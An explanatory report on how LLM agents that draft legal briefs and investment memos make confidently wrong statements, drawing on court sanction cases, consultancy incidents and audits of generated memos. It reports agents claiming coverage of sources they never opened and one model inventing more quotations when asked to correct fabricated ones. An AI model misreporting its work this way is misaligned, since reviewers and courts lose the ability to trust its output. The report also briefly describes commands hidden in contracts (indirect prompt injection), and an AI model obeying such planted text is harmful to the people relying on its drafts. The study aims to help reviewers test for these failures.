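# How LLM agents that draft legal and financial documents fail under adversarial inputs, and how reviewers test for it

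## Drafting agents, their inputs and what counts as a confidently wrong document

A drafting agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to generate more text. The agent gathers material, writes a document and may revise it, with little or no human drafting. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that attorneys, litigants without an attorney and judges now use language models for court documents. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turn a company's filings into a finished analyst's memo. Some of what these agents write is wrong but reads exactly like the rest. Reviewers look for the conditions that cause these errors, mostly by giving an agent difficult or misleading inputs and comparing its draft with the sources and the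 law.

### One draft, from instruction to release

Suppose a client wants to buy a company, and the client's law firm asks an agent for a memo on the company's contracts, disputes and finances.

The agent receives an instruction typed by a partner at the firm, along with the firm's template and standing rules. Part of the instruction comes from the client and can include the client's mistaken beliefs about the company. The instruction also specifies what the agent may rely on. Luo and colleagues confined their memo agents to a source bundle, a fixed set of documents that the draft must draw on and that reviewers later check it against. In the prompt, they ranked the documents (regulatory filings first, then earnings releases, supplements and call transcripts) and instructed the agents to write that an item was not disclosed, rather than guess, when the information was unavailable.

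When an agent retrieves documents, outsiders control what is available to it. The seller, who is on the other side of the deal, decides which of the company's papers go into the data room, an online document store. Case law comes from a publisher and market data from a vendor. Anthropic's product page *Agents for financial services* lists connections to FactSet, PitchBook, deal data rooms and libraries of expert interviews, along with subagents, which are additional models that do part of the job and return results. At this stage the agent does the searching, and a document it never opens cannot inform the memo. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, ran agents 12,510 times on legal assignments and found that some claimed to have covered sources they had never opened.

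The agent then reads contracts whose wording the seller chose, and conversion software determines how much of a table or scan survives. Instructions and documents both reach the model as text, so a sentence inside a contract can work as a command. Google's security team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), distinguishes malicious commands that an attacker types into the prompt from those hidden in outside material such as emails and documents. A command hidden in a source document is a planted instruction, or indirect prompt injection. An agent can also misread a document when there is no attacker. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in what a legal agent writes about the law from errors in how it got there, such as calling the wrong tool, misreading what a tool returned or forgetting an earlier turn. A misread ruling and an invented one can lead to the same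 false sentence in a memo, and a reader may not be able to tell from the finished text which happened.

While drafting, the model can draw on material from its training, which nobody in the deal controls and which may be out of date. Some designs try to keep that material out of the numbers. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) describes a banking pipeline in which a separate calculation engine does the arithmetic and writes a file with one key for every number. The model then drafts three documents from that file, for the executive committee, the risk committee and the client, and cites each number by its key. This should prevent copying errors, but a wrong figure in the file will appear in all three documents, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right.

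When an agent revises a document, its inputs can include a partner's comments, last year's memo, or text that the user wrote before the agent was involved. The experiment in *In With the Old* (2026) starts from such user-written text and tests whether a model can find what it lacks under given requirements, ask the user for the missing elements, and work the answers in. A wrong answer would put an error into the document on the user's word. Agents can also damage a document while editing it. Geng and Liu saw them drop required sections partway through an edit.

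A person or a program makes the final check. Geng and Liu built automatic audits of citations, dates, numbers and required sections, which the ordinary agents in their comparison lacked. Anthropic says users review and approve the work before it goes to a client or is filed. Luo and colleagues examined Anthropic's published reference agents for finance and found no systematic check of individual claims against the sources, so the analyst who reads the draft has to check them. Even a careful check against the data room will pass a false figure that the seller put there.

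### Where a bad input comes from

Some bad inputs are noise, such as a scan that turns an 8 into a 3 or a table that loses its column headings. Others are honest mistakes, as when a bookkeeper enters a full-year figure in a quarterly row or a client misremembers a date. Slant in an interested party's document is harder to spot because every sentence may be true, as when a seller's presentation leads with the one division that grew or an opponent's brief quotes only the half of a paragraph that helps its case.

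Attackers can forge documents as well as plant instructions. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave that release to three recent models acting as traders, and all three sold their whole position. Those models were trading, not drafting, but an agent that writes investment memos from a news feed could receive a similar forgery.

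In everyday usage, "adversarial" describes a deliberate attack, such as a hidden command, and perhaps a one-sided summary. Testers also apply it to accidental problems, such as a blurred scan or a mistyped figure. Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* covers "malicious or inadvertently harmful input". The wider sense is reasonable because a tester can produce any of these inputs on purpose. The model receives only the characters, so a revenue figure with two digits swapped is the same input whether a tired clerk or a fraudster swapped them.

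How much a test failure matters depends partly on whether the input that caused it would come from an attacker or an accident. Unlike a scanning error, an attacker can study the agent's response to a failed attempt and try something else. If a tester needs a thousand attempts to find wording that breaks the agent, the result is alarming when a hostile seller could run the same search, but close to irrelevant when only a bad scan could produce that wording. The share of tests an agent fails is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail in real use.

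### The kinds of error

Liu and colleagues drew their categories of citation error from real court filings, and Luo and colleagues asked an investment practitioner to compare generated memos closely with their sources. Examples that name a case or a company come from those two works, and the others are illustrations.

| Error | In a legal document | In a financial document |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a citation, quotation, figure or fact that exists nowhere | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | A memo gives revenue guidance for a company that issued none. |
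| Misrepresentation: a real source cited for something that is not in it | A brief in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on how precisely a plaintiff must identify defamatory words. The decision does not address the point. | A memo cites the cash flow statement for free cash flow and gives operating cash flow. |
| False quotation | A filing in *Harris v. Take-Two* quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO* that the decision does not contain. | A memo quotes the chief executive in words absent from the call transcript. |
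| Wrong figure | A contract review gives a liability cap of $5 million. The clause sets $500,000. | A memo has sales up 3% where the company reported a 3% fall. |
| Wrong period | A memo allows 30 days for an appeal. The applicable rule allows 14. | A Home Depot memo lists full-year product sales as quarterly ones. |
| Omission | A review reports a right to terminate and leaves out the notice condition. | A memo reports a jump in profit and leaves out the one-off property sale behind it. |
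| False statement that something was not disclosed | A memo reports no change-of-control clause. One of the leases has one. | The same Home Depot memo gives comparable sales growth as "not disclosed". The earnings release reports 0.8%. |

Luo and colleagues print the full Home Depot memo, which covers the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024. Its section on the latest quarter gives net sales of $39.7 billion, then a few lines later lists sales of $52.8 billion, $51.8 billion and $48.6 billion for three product groups. These add up to $153.2 billion, almost four times the quarter's net sales, and fit only the company's full-year sales of about $159.5 billion. A reader could catch the error by adding the three figures, but Luo and colleagues' automatic verifier labelled all three lines "partially verified" because it had matched one of the two figures in each.

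A reviewer who checks a draft claim by claim will miss omissions, because an omission leaves no sentence to check. False non-disclosure, where the draft wrongly says that something was not disclosed, does appear in the text. One passage in the source documents is enough to refute such a statement, but confirming it means searching all of them.

### Three senses of "confident"

In the simplest sense, a document is confidently wrong when it states an error without a qualifier such as "appears", "may" or "we could not confirm", so the error reads as settled. Luo and colleagues cite field research finding that accountants check AI output selectively, and most closely where it signals low confidence. A generated memo contains no such signal, so a selective reader can't tell which parts to check first.

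Testers can also express confidence as a number by asking the agent how sure it is, measuring the probability that the model assigns to its own words, or counting how often repeated runs agree. The verifier in the memo study attaches a confidence grade to its verdicts, and it recorded "high" for the missing Home Depot figure. The memo itself has no such grades. Whether these grades deserve trust depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that prove right.

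The remaining sense is a failure to abstain. Abstention means declining to state something because the sources do not settle it, and an agent that fills the gap anyway is overconfident even if it adds "probably". In the Home Depot entry, "Not disclosed" is a false and unqualified claim about what the company published, although it resembles an abstention. "Not found in the files searched" would have been a weaker claim.

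A document is confidently wrong if it makes at least one material statement that the sources or the law contradict or do not support, and gives that statement without a warning. This definition does not use probabilities, because the reader of a memo never sees them. A general notice that AI makes mistakes should not count as a warning, since it does not help the reader pick out the figure to doubt. The Home Depot memo carries the opposite kind of notice, an assurance that it uses only the files for the quarter. Luo and colleagues define "contaminated" memos more narrowly, as those with at least one claim that directly contradicts the official disclosures. A claim that the sources merely fail to support does not count.

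### What a failure mode is

To predict when an agent will next make a wrong statement, a reviewer needs to identify a failure mode, because a list of past errors gives little idea of when to expect another. A failure mode has three parts: a condition under which the agent goes wrong, the behaviour that follows, and the consequence for whoever relies on the document. This scheme resembles an older one from computer engineering, described in Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, in which a fault becomes active and produces an error, the error propagates into a failure, and that failure can cause another fault. The last step also applies to drafting, since a false figure in this year's memo may be a source for next year's.

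The false "not disclosed" shows how hard the condition can be to establish. The behaviour is that the agent writes the phrase about a figure that is in the earnings release, and the consequence is that a reader will conclude that a retailer withheld one of the main measures of its trade. The prompt told the agent to use that phrase for missing information, but this instruction can't be the whole condition, because Luo and colleagues gave it to four agents and got very different results. Each agent wrote 360 memos. OpenAI's Codex produced 132 false statements of this kind, Alibaba's Qwen produced two, and Claude and DeepSeek produced none.

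The way the agents ran might matter, since Codex and Claude worked through command-line tools while DeepSeek and Qwen received the whole bundle in a single prompt. But Claude's clean record suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Perhaps the cause is the instruction combined with something particular to Codex. Finding out would require rerunning the agents with only that instruction removed from the prompt.

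The same kind of error can have minor or serious consequences. An agent that misreads a number may cite page 511 to a judge for a passage on page 514, or it may give a client the wrong deadline for filing a lawsuit.

### Why there is seldom one right answer

Legal examiners have long tried something close to comparing each draft with a model document and counting the differences, with discouraging results. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written legal answers, starts from the observation that no answer key can list every acceptable text. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and a single professor's grades had a reliability of only .58, where 1 would be perfect. Graders of a German mock exam did have a model solution, but the highest and lowest grades for the same script still differed by an average of 6.47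 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Under German examination law, an examiner must not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, or penalise an early error again in the steps that follow from it. Nagl's review focuses mainly on exams and does not claim that its findings apply to memos or contracts. Deciding what counts as an error seems at least as hard in those documents, because a practising lawyer also has to choose what to argue and for whom. Similarly, two analysts can write investment memos from the same accounts, one cautious and one optimistic, without either making an error.

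Reviewers can check single statements objectively, such as whether the earnings release contains a figure of 0.8%. Luo and colleagues therefore split each memo into claims, compare those with the source bundle, and leave the memo's overall verdict on the company out of the error count. A match shows only that the claim agrees with the bundle, which may itself be wrong or incomplete.

Some statements are contestable even at this scale. Checking whether a cited case exists is usually easy, but lawyers often disagree about what a real case stands for, and the line between a bold reading and a misrepresentation is partly a matter of judgment. Counting errors also takes judgment. The Home Depot memo describes the missing sales figure as "not disclosed" in three sections, which makes three false statements but arguably only one mistake.

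In black-box evaluation, the reviewer sees only the agent's inputs and outputs. White-box evaluation also gives the reviewer access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its internal activity as it writes.

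## Errors found in court filings and published reports

Most of the public evidence about AI errors in finished documents comes from courts. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up the cases cited in a brief, and a judge who finds a false one often describes it in a published decision. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin lists such decisions from around the world in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that the database contained 2,203 court matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

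### What the database counts

Charlotin lists a case if a court found, or at least implied, that someone relied on AI-invented content, typically a citation to a nonexistent decision. An opposing party's accusation is not enough, but he includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to list every fake citation or every filing that AI helped to write.

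Attributing these errors to AI is sometimes a guess. In 2023 an appeal court in Western Australia found that a self-represented man had cited fictitious authorities, and suggested that a program such as ChatGPT had "perhaps" helped him. Charlotin lists the tool as "Implied". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reproduces a Michigan ruling on a government brief that cited "Taylor v. Hott". The judge could find no such case, and the page reference led to a decision about commercial arbitration, so she concluded that AI had probably produced the citation.

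She may well be right, but people also get citations wrong without AI. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) describes a 2024 notice in which a federal appeals court told lawyers to check their filings and then cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), on bankruptcy appeals. It apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on disciplining lawyers. A law firm and another judge repeated the mistake, and there is no sign that AI caused it. Dropping a digit is an ordinary human error, but an invented case with an invented quotation is much harder to explain that way.

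The database has grown quickly. It had 129 cases when The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) reported on it, including over 30 that Charlotin had added in May 2025, roughly one a day. It listed 1,352 in late April 2026, and by 19 October Charlotin had added another 851, almost five a day. Some of this increase may come from judges checking more often and readers sending in more cases. But a separate Canadian tracker, Courtready.ca, also shows yearly increases, with 8 decisions from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from 2026 up to 24 September, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

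Totals also depend on which cases a tracker includes. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October by counting both suspected and confirmed cases. Charlotin had counted 59 British cases when his total was 1,600, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The two counts come from different dates, so the inclusion rule explains only part of the gap.

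None of these counts gives a document error rate, the share of documents that contain at least one wrong statement, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to draft. Vaquill AI (2026) found 1,492 American cases in the database on 10 October. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* puts the civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025 at 633,000. Dividing the first figure by the second would give a reassuringly small but almost meaningless number, because we don't know how many of those cases involved AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

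### Which errors get noticed

Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support. In the Canadian count, 230 of 284 decisions (81%) involved cases that do not exist. A single filing can contain both kinds of error. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 New York case, Charlotin records ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation.

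These proportions probably reflect how errors are checked as much as how AI fails. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case name in a minute, but finding a misrepresentation requires reading the decision. Judges may also leave out doubtful examples on purpose. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026) quotes the judges as explaining that they counted only clear instances and would otherwise have had "far more". A database that relies on such decisions will overcount fabrication relative to subtler errors.

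We also can't compare the error rates of different kinds of tools without knowing how many filings each kind produced. The Straits Times reports that most people in the database used mainstream chatbots, especially ChatGPT, and that the data suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable. But specialised tools may make errors that are harder to spot.

The Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, a drug-trafficking appeal, in April 2026. According to the judges' account in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026), a member of the defence lawyer's staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, a legal AI tool from Westlaw, and the tool wrote a first draft. The lawyer then worked on it for six hours. Every authority at issue was genuine, but three quotations appeared nowhere in the sources, and the brief said that one decision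 had reversed a heavier sentence when the court had upheld it. Checking only that the authorities existed would have missed these errors. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Farris is closer to the drafting agents described earlier than most cases in the database are. Many of the others involve people with no legal training who asked a chatbot for help, and 83% of the Canadian decisions concerned people representing themselves. The database is therefore better evidence that certain errors reach real courts than it is of how often a law firm's agent will make them.

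### How false text got past review

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer, asked a federal court to dismiss a trademark claim against his client in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in his brief did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla questioned him under oath about how they got into the brief.

Feldman said he had lost access to his usual research database and had no time to visit a law library. He found cases through Google and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, first with the research tool vLex, then with the citation checker Paxton AI, and then with AI once more, but he never checked the citations himself. He suspected that one of these rounds had introduced the errors.

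Failla did not find this credible and accepted only that AI had invented the cases. Flycatcher is therefore poor evidence that an AI checker turns good citations into bad ones. It might show that three rounds of AI review can miss 14 nonexistent cases, but that depends on Feldman's word that the reviews took place.

Feldman filed two more false citations after a lawyer for another defendant had warned him about the errors in the first brief. His written explanation to the court attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article about *Mata*. His next brief cited a nonexistent "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC" in place of a real New York case, *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*. He and the other parties had already cited the real case correctly, and his brief referred to the pages of an opponent's brief that cited it. Judge Failla concluded that AI had produced the false citation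 and that Feldman had not verified it. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client.

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana injury case, a lawyer used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk who checked the first draft found invented quotations. The lawyer showed Claude the errors and asked it to fix them. Claude returned a version with more invented material, which the lawyer filed without reviewing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reproduces the May 2026 order. The Straits Times reports that the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000.

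It is unclear whether Claude had the text of the cited decisions while it revised. Without that text, it could not look up the quotations the lawyer asked it to correct and would probably invent more. The failure is more worrying if Claude did have the text. In either case, the clerk had checked a different draft from the one that was filed. The lawyers in *Mata* had made a similar mistake when the court challenged their cases, submitting copies of the missing decisions that ChatGPT had also generated.

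In the Mississippi case, the faulty document was a judge's own order. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. Grassley (2025), a US senator, listed the order's errors in a letter to the judge. It named people who were not parties, misquoted the law, made factual claims that the record did not support and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate replaced the order. Smith (2025) reported in *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* that he declined to say what had happened.

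The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) quotes an October letter in which one of the judges explained the errors. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information about the case, and that an early draft had gone out before the usual reviews, which include a citation check.

The replacement order removed other errors but still cited a nonexistent decision, according to the appeal judges quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). Wingate then incorporated that order into a later, longer-lasting injunction. The false citation went undetected for about a year, until the appeal hearing, which Brewer (2026) covered on 1 September in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

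On 22 October 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), Judge Wingate had called the errors clerical and said they did not affect his legal reasoning. The appeal judges rejected that explanation and also thought his reasoning was bad. They wrote that the lower court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored the governing law. They could not tell from the finished order whether a person or a program had made the legal errors.

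Briefs can contain invented facts too. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes a New Mexico criminal appeal in which the defence lawyer's brief included testimony from four people who did not exist and false testimony from three others. He admitted that he had not checked the facts or the law before filing.

Nobody attacked the AI system in any of these cases. The closest thing to a hostile input came from a user. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a Guardian report about a police officer who uploaded interviews with a victim's mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. It is unusual for the prompt to be public. Judges mostly ask whether the lawyer checked the result, so if a document from the other side had contained a planted instruction,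 the decision might never mention it. The lack of attacks in the database is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Does a fake citation mean that no real one exists?

In a footnote in *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that AI is more likely to invent authorities when few or none "clearly satisfy the user's request" (quoted in Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*). The judges gave the example of a lawyer who asks for a citation for a principle that has no support. They inferred that a fake case may be a sign of a meritless argument.

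The first part is plausible, because a request for a citation implies that one exists, and Charlotin told The Straits Times that legal citations follow such a regular format that a model can easily generate false ones. In Demir's experiment, language models often chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing. Whiting adds little evidence, because the judges never learned how the false citations arose. The judges asked the lawyers whether they had used AI, but according to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys For Fake Citations* (2026), the lawyers did not seriously respond.

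The other cases give the hypothesis mixed support. Farris fits fairly well, since the brief claimed that the court had reversed sentences "on similar facts" but cited a decision that did not reverse the sentence. The false Himmelstein citation does not fit, because a real case on the relevant statute was already in the court file.

A fake citation is even weaker evidence that the argument lacks merit. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5% of requests concern points that no real case supports, and that a model invents a citation for 20% of those requests but only 2% of the rest. Fabrication would then be ten times as likely when support is missing, but about two thirds of the fake citations would concern points that real cases support. The judge in Louisiana granted part of the motion despite the false quotations, and Charlotin says that other lawyers have also won on the merits after filing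 such material.

Testing the hypothesis properly would require giving an agent similar requests on points with and without supporting authority and comparing the results. Court decisions can't provide that comparison because they rarely include the requests that produced correct citations.

### Consultancy reports and financial memos

In the best-known consultancy case, Deloitte agreed in 2025 to repay part of its fee for a report to Australia's federal employment department on a system that automates welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that was outside her field and that he had never heard of. The book and several other sources did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version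 disclosed the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

Later that year The Independent, a Canadian news site, found citations to nonexistent papers in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of the citations.

Both reports were public and had reference lists, so outsiders could catch the same easily checked errors that dominate the court cases. Neither was an investment memo, which usually stays inside a firm or goes to a client under a duty of confidence. Its readers are generally on the same side as its writers, and if someone finds a wrong figure, the firm can correct it without telling anyone. A bad investment doesn't expose the error either, since investments lose money for many reasons.

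The errors themselves may also raise less suspicion that AI was involved. The Home Depot memo that listed full-year sales as quarterly sales used real figures in the wrong place. A human analyst could have made the same mistake, so a reader who spotted it would have little reason to blame AI. We should therefore expect few public cases from finance even if such errors are common.

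## Audits of complete drafts against their sources

Court decisions and news reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed. In an audit, researchers have agents write a set of documents and then check every factual statement in them. Nobody tries to mislead the agents, so the audit provides the baseline error rate that any test with hostile inputs needs. If about four in ten memos contain a false statement without any tampering, a false statement in a memo written from a tampered contract is weak evidence that the tampering caused it.

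### How the memo audit worked

Luo and colleagues, whose memo study is the source of the Home Depot example, audited complete drafts against their sources. The study covers 30 public companies, three from each of ten sectors, over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. They built a source bundle for each company in each quarter, 360 in all, and had four agents each write a memo of 900 to 1,200 words from every bundle, for a total of 1,440 memos.

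Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two systems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash, had no command-line tools, so they wrote their half of the memos in a single call and could not reopen a file to check a number.

A program split the memos' tables and prose into 77,272 claims. Luo and colleagues checked 500 by hand and found that all 500 preserved the memo's meaning. A second program, the verifier, then checked each claim according to its type. It looked up revenue figures, recalculated growth rates from the two underlying values, and, for claims about what caused a change, searched the text for the company's own explanation. Before comparing a claim with a piece of evidence, it confirmed that both concerned the same company, period, unit, metric and accounting basis, since a quarterly figure does not contradict a full-year one. Every claim received one of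 five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Matching evidence supports the claim | 47.37% | 37.27% | 45.79% | 44.04% |
| Partially verified | Evidence supports the main statement but not every detail | 26.56% | 42.48% | 35.46% | 37.44% |
| Not applicable | An opinion, a disclaimer or other text with no fact to check | 19.11% | 8.40% | 9.67% | 10.62% |
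| Unverified | A checkable claim that the available evidence does not settle | 5.19% | 10.57% | 7.92% | 6.71% |
| Refuted | Matching evidence contradicts a material part of the claim | 1.77% | 1.28% | 1.17% | 1.19% |

### Claim errors and document errors

The bottom row gives the claim error rate, the share of checked statements that are wrong, which ranged from 1.17% to 1.77%. The document error rate, the share of memos with at least one refuted claim, was much higher, at 36.94% for Codex, 40.28% for DeepSeek, 40.56% for Claude and 41.11% for Qwen. Price made little difference to these rates, although generating 360 memos cost about $543 with Codex and $16 with Qwen.

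A simple formula connects the two rates. Suppose a memo has *n* claims, each claim has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes no other more likely. The chance that every claim is right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

DeepSeek's memos averaged 48.4 claims, with an error rate of 1.17%. Raising 0.9883 to the power 48.4 gives about 0.57, so the formula predicts errors in about 43% of memos. For Codex, with 63.2 claims and a rate of 1.77%, it predicts 68%. Luo and colleagues present the formula only as an illustration because they expect errors to cluster. The predictions in the next table come from applying the formula to their totals.

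| Agent | Refuted claims per memo | Affected memos, predicted | Affected memos, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.12 | 68% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 0.64 | 47% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.57 | 43% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 0.63 | 47% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

At a claim error rate of 1.2%, the formula predicts at least one error in 45% of documents with 50 claims and 91% of documents with 200. To keep 95% of 50-claim documents free of errors, an agent could get at most about one claim in a thousand wrong.

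### Why the errors cluster

The formula works fairly well for three of the agents and badly for Codex, whose 402 refuted claims were in only 133 memos. Twenty-five Codex memos, 7% of the total, had six or more refuted claims each and together contained at least 150 of the 402. If Codex's errors were independent, only about one memo in a thousand would have six or more.

Repetition probably explains much of this. The Home Depot memo has seven refuted claims, but they concern only four facts. Three repeat "not disclosed" for comparable sales growth, two make the same false statement about US sales and foreign sales, and two give a figure for sales per square foot that does not match the filings. Without its 132 false statements that information was not disclosed, Codex would have a claim error rate of 1.19%, the same as Qwen's, so its higher error rate comes from a single type of statement.

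Uneven difficulty would also concentrate the errors in fewer documents than the formula predicts. A company that reorganised its divisions halfway through the year might cause several unrelated mistakes in one memo, while a simpler company causes none. Separating the two explanations would require grouping the refuted claims by the fact they concern and counting the groups in each memo, which Luo and colleagues did not do.

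Clustering also changes which agent looks best, since Codex has the highest claim error rate but the lowest document error rate. The document rate is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a memo needs checking, while the number of distinct mistakes may matter more to someone who has to correct the memos. The choice of what to count also affects tests with misleading inputs. If one misread figure appears in the summary, the table and the conclusion, counting wrong claims makes the input look three times as harmful as counting wrong facts does.

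### What the labels miss

Human reviewers checked 200 of the "refuted" labels and confirmed 188 (94%). Most of the disagreements involved the reporting period, the definition of a metric, or evidence too weak to contradict the claim. If 6% of all "refuted" labels are wrong, correcting those labels would lower the document error rates by at most 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the agent.

Errors that the verifier missed are a bigger concern. Luo and colleagues also reviewed a sample of the "verified" labels, but their paper has unfilled placeholders where the results should be. The verifier gave that label to 33,878 claims. If 3% of those labels were wrong, the verifier missed about 1,000 errors, roughly as many as the 1,063 it caught.

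The claim error rate also depends on which claims are in the denominator. Luo and colleagues divide by all extracted claims, including opinions and claims the verifier could not settle. Dividing only by the claims the verifier fully verified or refuted gives 2.5 to 3.6%, about twice the published rates. Neither figure counts statements as errors if the sources fail to support them but don't contradict them.

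Counting every "unverified" claim as an error would overstate the number of errors, though. The verifier found no evidence for the Home Depot memo's statement that the quarter ended on February 2, 2025, but the study's record for that memo lists the same date. The verifier also missed a probable error. The memo reports a 0.3% fall in sales of decor products, then states in the next sentence that "no listed driver declined year over year". The verifier marked that sentence "partially verified" because it had found related evidence.

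The investment practitioner closely read output from three of the four agents, all except Qwen, and identified four patterns of error. These patterns give some idea of what the labels did not capture.

In a time error, the memo includes events from outside the reporting period, sometimes presenting a later development as established fact. The bundle for that quarter could not have contained that development, so it probably came from the model's training data. Nothing in the bundle contradicts it either, so the verifier may label it "unverified" even when the memo's whole outlook depends on it.

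In a unit error, the agent gives the wrong size or sign for a figure that is in the source, such as reporting a decline as growth. In a context error, it takes information from the wrong place in the right document, such as by swapping two neighbouring rows in a table of management's forecasts. In a concept error, it treats two different measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow, as the same.

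The practitioner's review was meant to illustrate these patterns and did not count them, so we don't know how common each one is. A human reader found swapped rows in a table of management's forecasts, yet the part of the verifier that compared claims with those forecasts refuted no claims from any agent. Another part of the verifier may have caught the swap, or most errors in forecasts may have gone undetected.

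The published error rates for documents are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because the agents were given official documents about large companies and did not have to search for anything. A busy analyst who gives an agent an incomplete set of documents might get worse drafts.

### Sound analysis and wrong facts

Luo and colleagues did not audit any memos written by people, so we can't tell from their study whether 40% is worse than a human analyst would do. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) compared AI reports with professional ones, though mainly on other qualities. They collected 100 analyst reports on 25 large American companies and had four research agents, built on 2025 models, write reports on the same companies and quarters.

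An AI judge graded the reports on a scale from 1 to 4. One firm's analysts averaged 2.84, and the agents averaged between 2.02 and 2.31. The analysts were better at forecasting revenue, with an average error of 10.64% against 18.65% or more for the agents. They were much worse at forecasting free cash flow, with an average error of 51.93% against 18.54% or less. These results don't supply the missing human error rate, because a poor forecast is not a false statement about a source.

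*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on separate parts of financial writing, using 4,800 tasks based on Chinese financial reports and market data. The models had to write open-ended analysis, make checks and calculations against a database, and find and correct errors that the researchers had inserted into long texts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.6 out of 100 for analysis but 25.7 for checking statements against the database. The scoring methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show how a document could contain persuasive reasoning about wrong figures.

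One of the study's main findings, that models can explain errors but struggle to correct them, depends on how answers are scored. The study averages an AI judge's mark with two automatic measures of how closely an answer resembles a reference text. On this combined score, explanations beat corrections by 20.2 points for misused terms, 9.7 for factual errors and 24.3 for faulty logic. On the judge's marks alone, the gap disappears. For factual errors, explanations received 57.7 and corrections 58.5.

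The models may have written poor corrections that the judge accepted, or good ones that differed from the reference wording. Either way, they were bad at finding the faulty sentence, with average scores of 40.0 for factual errors and just over 20 for the other two types.

### Errors added while editing

Luo and colleagues checked first drafts, but most professional documents go through several revisions. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage that LLM editing causes with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 professional fields.

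Laban and colleagues tested 19 models with edits that can be undone. In one example, the model receives a charity's accounting ledger and splits it into files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would return the original, so any difference is damage, and nobody has to write a reference answer. A program compares the content of the two versions, ignoring harmless changes such as 200 grams becoming 0.2 kilograms. Each test chained ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in total.

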